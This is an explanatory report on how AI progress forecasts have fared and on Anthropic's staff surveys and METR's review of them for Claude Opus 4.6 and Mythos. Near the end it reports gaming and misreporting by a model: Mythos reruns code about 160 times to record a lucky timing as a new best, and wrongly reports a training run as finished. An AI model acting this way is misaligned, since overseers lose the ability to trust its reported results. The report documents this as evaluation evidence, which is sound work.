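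## Forecasts of AI progress that have come due

Someone who expects AI to do nearly all mental work by 2030 has more reason to fear a catastrophe in 2035 than someone who doesn't expect this until 2080. Estimates of risk therefore depend partly on beliefs about how fast AI is improving, and researchers can score many of those beliefs within a year or two. A large panel of experts has mostly expected slower progress than has occurred. A small group known for a dramatic scenario about 2027 expected faster progress, and its forecasts seemed too fast until the autumn of 2026.

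### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in November 2025. The panel is a chosen group of 339 experts who make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Because the same people answer repeatedly for three years, the institute can track how individuals change their minds, which isn't possible with the AI Impacts surveys.

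The Forecasting Research Institute picked the experts itself, so they are not a random sample of any profession. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, about four-fifths of the panel, answered the second survey. They included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Some of the superforecasters come from Tetlock's original tournament for the American intelligence agencies, as *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains.

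Open Philanthropy, which also helps fund the AI Impacts surveys, recommended a grant of $1,071,000 for the panel as part of its work on AI risk. Arvind Narayanan, who thinks governments should ignore probabilities of extinction, is a co-author of the paper. His involvement is consistent with that view, because most of LEAP's questions are about outcomes that people will be able to check.

For many questions, panelists forecast a number for a given date, such as the best score on a coding test or the capacity of the world's largest data centres. Other questions use the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The panel's own later opinion decides the answers to a few questions. For example, artificial general intelligence will count as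 having arrived when more than half of the panelists agree that it has.

### Too slow on coding

In late 2025 LEAP asked experts to forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had also underestimated progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

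A reader objected that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Before GPT-5.2, the top four models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. By that count, the new model added only two.

Luck could explain part of such a small difference. A model that can solve 14% of these problems on average would get at least five out of 15 right about one time in twenty. But the question was about the best score by any model. When many models take a short test, one of them will probably be lucky, and good forecasters should have allowed for this.

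### The length of task AI can finish

The evaluation organisation METR measures how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before an AI model's success rate drops below 80%. In April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours. LEAP asked what it would be at the end of the year, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the rise that experts expected by December had happened in under three weeks.

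The forecast could still prove right, because the question covers the rest of 2026, but it was low compared with the recent trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December means doubling about every seven months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had just shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. If the record doubled every 4 to 4.5 months, it would reach about 5.5 to 6.5 hours by December, and even doubling every 5.5 months would bring it to 4.3.

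The experts' longer-term forecast implies a much sharper slowdown. They gave 2030 as the median year for a record of eight hours. On their figures, the record would take at least three years to rise from 3.4 hours to eight, which is little more than one doubling. The superforecasters gave 2028. When the two groups disagreed in earlier surveys, the experts usually expected more progress.

One explanation is that people extended an older trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence on three of four measures that progress had sped up compared with a straight line drawn from 2023 onwards. The change seems to have come with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A forecaster who gave the years before those models as much weight as the years after would predict too little progress.

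### Three scenarios and a vote

LEAP's first survey also described three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. In the "slow" one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, robots in some homes can slowly load a dishwasher, and scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

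A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), argues that the survey's slow scenario still includes a great deal of progress. Respondents had no option in which AI stagnates, and the label "slow" may have led them to treat an ambitious future as the minimum to expect. The critic notes that the forecasting site Metaculus, which tends to predict fast progress, did not expect household robots like those in the slow scenario until 2032.

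One of the report's authors replied in a personal capacity that respondents only had to choose the scenario that matched best, so someone who expected stagnation could choose "slow". Some people had complained that the slow scenario had already happened. The best-match instruction answers the complaint about the missing option, but people who understand it can still be influenced by the label. The author said that LEAP includes tests for such framing effects. The software part of the slow scenario looked much less ambitious once a model could finish three-hour tasks 80% of the time.

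The critic was clearly right about another problem. Respondents had predicted what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, and the institute had presented those vote shares as if they were the probabilities of the scenarios.

Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so rapid that every panelist votes for "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. The vote share she expects on average is 23%. Another forecaster is certain that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 23% of panelists will vote for "rapid". He also answers 23%, though he sees no chance that most panelists will vote that way. The first forecaster would have to answer 0% if she reported the most likely vote share instead of the average.

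The report's author defended the format because it lets the institute reward accurate answers to questions that no measurement can settle. But the institute changed the wording, and since December 2025 the report has described the 23% as the average expert's estimate of the share of panelists who will choose the rapid scenario. Journalists who quote it as the chance of rapid progress are repeating the error.

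### The forecasters who expected more

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over the work of programmers early in 2027, speeds up AI research, and becomes far more capable than any human by the end of the year. Events in the story happen somewhat sooner than in the writers' median forecasts at the time, so its errors don't exactly match the errors in those forecasts. But it contains many numbers that anyone can check.

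In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* checked the scenario's predictions for 2025. For each one, it estimated how fast the world had moved compared with the scenario, with 100% meaning on schedule and 50% meaning half as fast. At 65%, an event that the scenario places a year after publication would take about eighteen and a half months. The table shows some of the results.

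| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 (72% at the start) | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall pace was 58% to 66%, depending on the method, and they summarised it as roughly 65%. They averaged the results by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting every prediction equally would have given a higher figure, with a mean of 75% or a median of 84%.

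Some grades depended on choices that only the forecasters could make. Progress on METR's task lengths was at 104% of the pace in one version of their model, but at 66% of the pace in the graph they originally published, which contained an error. Their lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the forecasters explained in a reply on Second Thoughts that this grade was so low mainly because they no longer believed their estimate for early 2025, the starting point, after a METR trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

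They graded the story's descriptions more loosely, with verdicts like "fairly accurate". One description was that companies would update their models frequently. They counted this as correct, but a reader complained that they had never defined "frequently".

People who grade their own forecasts have a reason to be generous. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside reader's assessment from that autumn, graded the AI 2027 forecast more generously than the forecasters did themselves. It put the world only about a month behind the forecast after five months, or a little over 80% of the predicted pace. This doesn't show that the self-grading was fair, but it counts against the suspicion that the forecasters were protecting their reputation.

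Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the story again in August 2026. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put progress at 70% to 90% of the story's pace, with 75% as the main estimate. The increase from 65% doesn't necessarily mean that progress had sped up, because they had changed which predictions they graded. They dropped the predictions of mid-2025 test scores, which had done badly, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, most of which had done well. Their least accurate prediction was about how much the public would care about AI.

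### Who was too slow and who was too fast

Up to the summer of 2026, the broad panel had expected too little progress and the AI Futures Project too much. Whether forecasts were too low or too high also depended on the question. In a forecasting survey for 2025, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. The same people's forecast for the AI companies' combined revenue was only about half the actual figure. One of them, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

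Ajeya Cotra, a researcher worried about AI risk, made an earlier forecast of when computers would be powerful enough for human-level AI, and it underestimated the pace of progress. Scott Alexander later reviewed her work and found that she was close on spending and the price of computing, according to a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that quotes him. But she assumed that better algorithms would add 30% a year to what AI could do with the same computing power, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by about 4, while 200% multiplies it by about 240.

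### Did they change their minds enough?

Nine months after the first LEAP survey, 264 experts and superforecasters answered the question about AI's impact by 2040 again, and their forecasts moved in the right direction. On Silver's scale, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. In the 2022 tournament, months of debate had left the superforecasters slightly less worried, so events may persuade them more than arguments do.

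It is hard to say whether these changes were large enough. Without the kind of answers that Tetlock collected beforehand, we can't tell how much a surprising coding score should change a forecast about 2040, though it probably shouldn't be much. The forecast for METR's task lengths is a better test, because it was about the near future and came after the coding score had shown that the median expert's forecast of progress was far too slow. The median forecast for task lengths still implied a slowdown, which suggests that many panelists had learned too little from their mistake.

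The AI Futures Project made much larger changes, in both directions. In December 2025 its new model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Kokotajlo's median for this event was then late 2029. He moved it to mid-2028 in April and to November 2027 in August. Lifland's median in the August update was January 2030.

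Judging by their own grading of AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland may at first have moved their forecasts too far into the future. If the world continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, allowing for slower growth in computing and staff, the final acceleration would begin in mid-2028. In February 2026, Kokotajlo still expected AI to automate coding in 2029, and Lifland in the early 2030s. They also had other evidence to consider, such as METR's trial with programmers, but most of what they learned during the rest of 2026 moved their forecasts closer to their original dates.

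The largest change came in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI had therefore sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the story. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. All of them now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

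If METR is right, the original forecast for 2025 looks more accurate than it did in February, and the forecasts that replaced it look less accurate. But METR would not be surprised if the true speed were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at the low end of that range AI's contribution would be far smaller. The forecasters published the 4% themselves and looked for the fault in their model, rather than using the defences that Tetlock's experts used.

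The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks that many people who revised their forecasts in November should have done so earlier. He argues that the companies had already been describing this acceleration, so METR's report shouldn't have been such a surprise. He also worries that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of AI replacing human researchers in 2027 a little below 50%. A forecaster who waits for one dramatic report and then shifts their forecast by a year or more has probably discounted the smaller signs that came before it. But waiting can be reasonable if those signs came from companies with an interest in sounding successful.

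### From capabilities to catastrophe

A forecast of catastrophe from AI combines at least two judgements: the probability that AI will become powerful enough to cause one by a certain date, and the probability that such AI would do so. Suppose a sceptic puts the first at 20% and the second at 2%, so her overall estimate is 0.4%. After several years of surprisingly fast progress, she raises the first to 80%, which brings her overall estimate to 1.6%. Someone who also puts the first at 80% but puts the second at 30% arrives at 24%, which is 15 times her estimate even though they now agree about capabilities.

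Accurate forecasts of AI capabilities are therefore a reason to trust the forecaster on the first judgement. The sceptic was wrong about something important and should raise her estimate fourfold. But no test score or revenue figure shows whether 2% or 30% is the better estimate for the second judgement.

The AI Futures Project is unsure what goals AI systems will develop. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that he and his co-authors gave only about a 10% or 20% chance to the goals in their story, where the systems come to value power and other things useful for almost any goal for their own sake. He thinks any specific guess about an AI's goals is unlikely to be right. Other goals could be just as dangerous, so this uncertainty doesn't make a catastrophe unlikely, but it shows that they claim to know much less about AI's goals than about its capabilities.

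Predictions about AI's behaviour have also been harder to grade. The story predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots threatened or insulted users without encouragement. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The forecasters couldn't decide whether this refuted the prediction, because users had provoked some of the behaviour. A reader of the grading remarked that nobody can yet measure a model's alignment the way they can measure its coding performance.

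The danger also depends on how people respond, so someone could predict AI's abilities to the month and still misjudge the risk. The story got several of these responses wrong. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, but this had apparently not happened by August 2026, which may mean a less intense race between China and the United States. But American companies were closer together than predicted, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* judges that OpenAI and Anthropic had not reached the level of security that the story's leading company has by then.

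In their November update, Lifland and his colleagues call for an urgent pause or slowdown, partly because they think companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their own researchers. METR's estimate supports the urgency because it suggests there is less time to solve the problem, but it is not evidence about how hard the problem is.

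## Staff assessments at Anthropic, and a trial that tested such assessments

Anthropic has surveyed its staff about how much AI speeds up research, and has used their answers to argue that a model was not yet able to replace them. People who work at AI companies use the newest models every day, so they might be the best judges of this, but their answers are useful only if they can tell how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR tested whether experienced software developers could tell, and they were wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower.

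### An hour's work with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

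METR also described the trial to 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning, and offered them more money for more accurate predictions of the result. The table applies each group's average answer to a job that takes an hour without AI.

| | Effect of AI on the time taken | Time for a one-hour job |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' prediction | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 38% less | 37 minutes |
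| Developers' prediction | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the true slowdown could have been very small. But chance can't easily explain the gap between the result and what everyone believed.

The developers predicted fairly well which jobs would take longer, but they were wrong about how AI would affect the time. The correlation between the predicted and actual time for a job was about 0.6, whether or not they could use AI.

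The developers had little chance to learn from experience whether AI made them faster, because a developer does each job once, either with AI or without it, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Kahneman and Klein warn about this lack of feedback, which can persist through years of daily practice. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work.

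Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI slows programmers down in general. These developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code, which made it hard for AI to help. People starting something small or working on unfamiliar code might have gained a lot. The models are also long out of date. The trial is now useful mainly for what it showed about self-assessment, since METR knows of no other study that compares people's estimates of AI's effect on their work with a measurement of that effect.

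### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial (METR, 2026). AI now seemed to save time. The returning developers took 18% less time with it (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

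METR considers these numbers unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some jobs out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer avoided jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another completed none of the jobs randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

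Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts two of them to two hours each and doesn't help with the other eight, so the total falls from 100 hours to 84, a saving of 16%. If she keeps those two jobs out of the trial, METR will measure no saving.

METR therefore thinks the real benefit was probably larger than measured. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) puts it at about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, compared with 6% in the original data. But nobody can be sure how much AI would have helped with jobs that developers never submitted. Measuring how long jobs took had also become harder, because developers would start an AI agent on one job and work on something else while it ran.

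The error of about 40 percentage points in the first trial therefore can't simply be subtracted from developers' estimates in 2026. Developers who now claim large gains may be overestimating them, as developers did in that trial, or AI may have improved enough that their claims are correct.

### Speed and value

Because the trials had become so difficult, METR also tried asking people more carefully. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers, and distinguished between how much faster they worked with AI and how much more valuable their work was. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week. But if the display doesn't matter much to her project and she wouldn't have built it otherwise, she has gained little of value.

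The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The three questions about value had lower medians, between 1.4 and 2 times. Two of those questions asked for roughly the same number in different words, but the answers did not match, so some respondents were probably unsure what they were estimating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, although the response rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts.

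METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suggests four possible reasons. Its staff knew about the 2025 trial and may have corrected their estimates accordingly, or corrected them too much. They may also do different work from other people, or be less free to switch to the kind of work where AI helps most. METR leans slightly towards the first explanation, but nobody has measured how much AI helps its staff, so their low estimates could also be wrong.

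METR looked more closely at the most extreme answers, which came from seven people who had said on at least two questions that AI made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could see the published work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. It had doubts about two more. A fifth did seem to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. It didn't have enough information to judge the last two. Because METR checked only very high answers, it could find exaggerations but not people who had underestimated AI's help.

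### Sixteen judges for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic relied on a much smaller survey when it released its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its safety policy at the time included a capability threshold for AI research, which a model would cross once it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic worries that such models could speed up AI development so much that its methods for assessing and reducing risk would stop working. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have to explain publicly how it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own goals.

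Anthropic used to check this partly with automated tests, since a model that failed them was clearly not ready to replace a researcher. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. One test was to make a computer program run faster, and Anthropic treated a 300-fold speedup as equal to 40 hours of an expert's work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with the help of experimental software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company therefore based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

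In the survey, Anthropic asked 16 people whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months if the company improved the software and tools around it. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who gave the more optimistic answers. Several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this view, such as doubting that the model could manage a week-long task even with human help. After these conversations, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher. It said the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

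The same people's estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. A 700% gain would mean doing eight days' work in one. Some jobs suit AI better than others, but a range this wide suggests that people also understood the question differently. In a larger Anthropic survey in late 2025, 132 engineers had reported a gain of about 50%, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*.

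Anthropic acknowledged that its decision was uncertain. It called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected a model to cross it soon. It also decided to publish a report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold. But Anthropic also used the survey in its February 2026 Risk Report, where it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research in any field was very low.

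### METR's review

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines that argument using unpublished material from Anthropic, including the survey questions.

The most serious problem with the questionnaire was its choice of answers. The lowest probability option for the main question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have to tick the same box as someone who thought it was almost zero. The question was about what the model could do, so 45% wouldn't mean a 45% chance of disaster, but it would be far too high to support a company's claim that the danger is very low because the model lacks the ability. METR recommends adding an option for less than 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

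The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the opening line described staff answers as one of the main inputs to that decision. A heading above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considers this a minor problem and finds nothing improper in telling people what a survey is for. Still, a respondent with no firm opinion could easily tell which answer the company expected.

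METR also calls the follow-up conversations a minor problem. It saw summaries of them and found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But even neutral conversations will bias the count if they are held only with people who gave worrying answers. Suppose that four of 16 employees really think the model qualifies, and that a quarter of each side misreads the question. One of the four then ticks "unlikely" by mistake, and three of the other twelve tick "likely", so six people appear worried. Talking only to those six corrects three mistakes and leaves a count of three, whereas talking to all 16 would also have corrected the fourth mistake and given the right count of four.

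METR also pointed out in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would be that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them after a conversation, and that one person didn't say. METR left this point out of an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the error.

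METR also doubts that staff can judge AI's abilities accurately, citing its own developer trial. The criticism is fair, but it does not show that the danger is greater than Anthropic claims. The developers in 2025 overestimated how much AI helped them. If Anthropic's staff make the same mistake, they will be too quick to believe that a model can replace a researcher, which makes their doubts that Opus 4.6 can do so more reassuring. But they also had to predict what the model could do with tools that nobody had built yet, and forecasters have often underestimated AI's progress. That could lead staff to underestimate the model, and nobody knows which error would be larger.

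Two of METR's other objections would apply even if every answer had been correct. First, a model could speed up AI development enormously without completely replacing researchers, for example by doing all the programming, running all the experiments and analysing the results while people chose only the overall direction. Second, Anthropic assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as work on biological weapons. METR thinks this is probably right, but says that Anthropic should have argued for it.

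### What sixteen answers can show

METR lists the small sample as another minor problem. Even if all 16 people had clearly said no, a sample that small could reveal little.

Suppose that 17% of Anthropic's technical staff believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. If Anthropic picked 16 of them at random, the chance that none would hold this view is

0.83¹⁶ = 0.05

or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, then, a count of zero is compatible with any share up to about 17%. Among 1,000 employees, that would be as many as 170 people. Leaving out the person who did not answer raises the limit to 18%. The answers that staff gave at first, before the conversations, are compatible with anything from 11% to 59%.

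These figures assume a random sample, but Anthropic did not draw one. It deliberately included people in general research and maintenance roles, because its earlier surveys had concentrated on enthusiastic users. This probably made the group more typical of the staff. It may also have made the group less informed, since Anthropic acknowledges that people who haven't used a model much can't judge it well.

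A larger sample would reduce this uncertainty, but it would still measure only what staff think. How much an outsider can learn about the model from their opinions depends on how accurate the staff are and whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an outsider starts with a 30% probability that the model can do the job, and believes that any one employee would judge this correctly 80% of the time. An employee is then four times as likely to say no if the model can't do the job as if it can. After one such answer, the outsider's odds fall from 3:7 to 3:28, or a probability of about 10%.

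If the 16 employees judged independently, each answer would divide the odds by four again, and the probability would be about one in ten billion. Nobody should be that confident, because the staff use the same tools, talk to each other and read the same leading heading on the questionnaire. If none of them can foresee what three months of better software would do, they will all be wrong together, and their 16 answers will provide little more evidence than one.

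### Agreement for other reasons

Despite these criticisms, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It says it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It based its agreement mostly on outside evidence, including its own tests of the model. The public had also been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated much of any dangerous field.

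Months of public use provide good evidence about a model, but that evidence comes too late to help a company decide whether to release it. It is also missing when a company keeps a model mostly to itself. In both cases, staff judgement matters more, and outsiders have less evidence to check it against.

A limitation of the review itself is that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic didn't, and it removed nothing from the text. METR was free throughout to say that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block a whole review.

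### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. The company offered it only to selected partners, mainly because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Its *System Card* (2026) includes a similar survey of 18 staff. One thought Mythos could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of improvements to the surrounding software.

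Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened with Opus 4.6, but this time it didn't hold those conversations. Publishing the first answers unchanged makes the survey easier to interpret, but discounting them because of conversations that never took place is less convincing.

Before any follow-up, five of 16 people had given answers other than "unlikely" for Opus 4.6, and five of 18 gave comparable answers for Mythos. The share hardly changed, although Anthropic considered Mythos a striking improvement. Respondents may have come to expect more of an entry-level researcher as the models improved. The two groups were also small and different, so the similar shares could be due to chance.

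The survey also mattered less than before because Anthropic had changed its safety policy. The new threshold for AI research is the ability to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or to speed up AI progress dramatically, for example by doubling its pace. A model could do an entry-level researcher's job and still be well below the new threshold.

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos than with no AI. The average answer was about fourfold, calculated as a geometric mean, which gives very high answers less weight than an ordinary average does. METR describes the survey as a Slack poll of 130 people.

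Anthropic says it takes the reported fourfold increase seriously, but estimates that overall progress had less than doubled. More productive researchers still need computing power to test their ideas, and doubling progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one staff reported.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes both parts of this. The post considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's staff get four hours of work out of every hour, in meetings and planning as well as programming. Its rough guess is a gain of about 1.55 times. But it also estimates that a gain of about five times would double the pace of AI progress, while Anthropic puts the required gain at around forty times. If the staff were right about the fourfold gain and Redwood Research about the fivefold requirement, Mythos would be close to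 doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic therefore needs to explain what its staff meant by productivity before anyone can tell how close the model is to that threshold.

An employee can give a very high answer in good faith. Suppose she spends half of a 40-hour week programming and the other half in meetings or waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the programming ten times as fast, those 20 hours shrink to two, and the week's work takes 22 hours. She is less than twice as productive overall, but she may think only of the programming and say ten times. If her whole team has to wait for the same computers, the company gains even less.

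### Claims that shrank

In the first weeks of using Mythos, some Anthropic staff claimed it had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic looked into each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, it became harder to say who deserved the credit once Anthropic had reconstructed the full sequence of events.

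Like the developer trial, this suggests that people can overestimate what AI has done for them, even when they are experts at building it. However, Anthropic admits that it followed up only the positive claims and didn't look for discoveries that researchers had credited to themselves while underestimating AI's contribution.

This matters for another part of Anthropic's argument. The company combines many test scores into an index of its models' abilities, and the index had been rising faster in the period leading up to Mythos. The new rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the old one, depending on where Anthropic divided the two periods. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the change, who said that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly, and it concluded that human research was the cause. Staff were again judging how much AI had contributed, and this time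 they had a natural reason to favour themselves. Anthropic keeps the details secret, though it shared more of them with outside reviewers.

Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion about Mythos than in its conclusion about any earlier model. METR later estimated that AI caused most of a doubling in the pace of Anthropic's progress, which suggests that the same conclusion may not hold for later models.

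Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* describes how Anthropic published more about staff opinions of Mythos when it released Opus 4.7. Anthropic judged that its later model, Mythos 5, was still "well below the capability level of our human engineers" at AI research and that its abilities had improved about as fast as expected. METR's tests were consistent with this. This outside check is worth more than another small poll because a test score, unlike a poll answer, can't be lowered in a follow-up conversation.

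### What staff notice

Outside tests have a weakness too, because a model can do very well on them and still be a poor substitute for a human colleague. Mythos beat the standard that Anthropic had set for top human performance on nearly all of its automated research tasks. Anthropic still judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, mainly because employees had used it every day and seen where it failed. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, made this judgement after talking to employees and watching how research was progressing.

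Anthropic published three examples of such failures. In one, an employee asked the model for a technical tutorial and found four errors in it. The employee twice asked the model to check its facts, and still found mistakes. The model also reported that a training run had finished, because it had mistaken the run's target for its progress so far.

In another case, an employee asked whether a piece of code was necessary. The model gave two confident but contradictory explanations, although a quick test would have settled the question. When the employee asked for the test, both explanations turned out to be wrong.

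In the third example, the model's job was to make a program faster. After the real improvements were done, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeating the same code to try to get a lucky measurement. It then recorded one unusually fast run as a new best, although it knew the typical time.

An automated test might well reward that last behaviour, because it would record only the best time. More generally, tests tend to use tasks with clear instructions and an answer that a computer can score quickly. But much of a researcher's work is deciding which problem is worth solving, noticing that a result looks suspicious, and changing a plan when new evidence comes in. Staff had complained that Opus 4.6 had weaknesses in skills like these, though several thought it had enough "raw power" for the job.

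Outside testers found something similar when they gave Mythos an unpublished machine-learning problem. Mythos rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6, and the testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement them. But Mythos was poor at judging the quality of its own ideas and drew conclusions too confidently. The testers worked separately from the staff who answered Anthropic's survey, so their agreement about the model's weaknesses is better evidence than a few more employees answering "unlikely" would be.

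Specific failures are also easier to examine than a probability. An outsider who reads about the 160 experiments can ask whether a better instruction would have prevented them, or whether the next model still does the same. Anthropic says several employees had been working on such problems for months, which gives reason to doubt that better instructions alone would solve them.

The examples still can't show how often the model fails, because Anthropic found them by searching internal reports of problems. A similar search of reports about newly hired researchers would also find some embarrassing mistakes. In a fairer comparison, experienced managers would judge a week's work by a new researcher and a week's work by the model without being told which was which.

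The failures also don't rule out a large effect on the pace of research, because a model that needs constant checking might still save its users a lot of time. Anthropic thinks that narrow abilities are unlikely to speed up progress dramatically without obvious signs, but outsiders can't easily check this judgement either.

### Better questions for staff

METR thinks companies should keep surveying their staff, because surveys are cheap and reach people who have used models not seen outside the company. It recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or people who study productivity instead of relying on each employee's view of their own work. It would also like to survey the same people repeatedly, to compare the gains they expected with the gains they later report.

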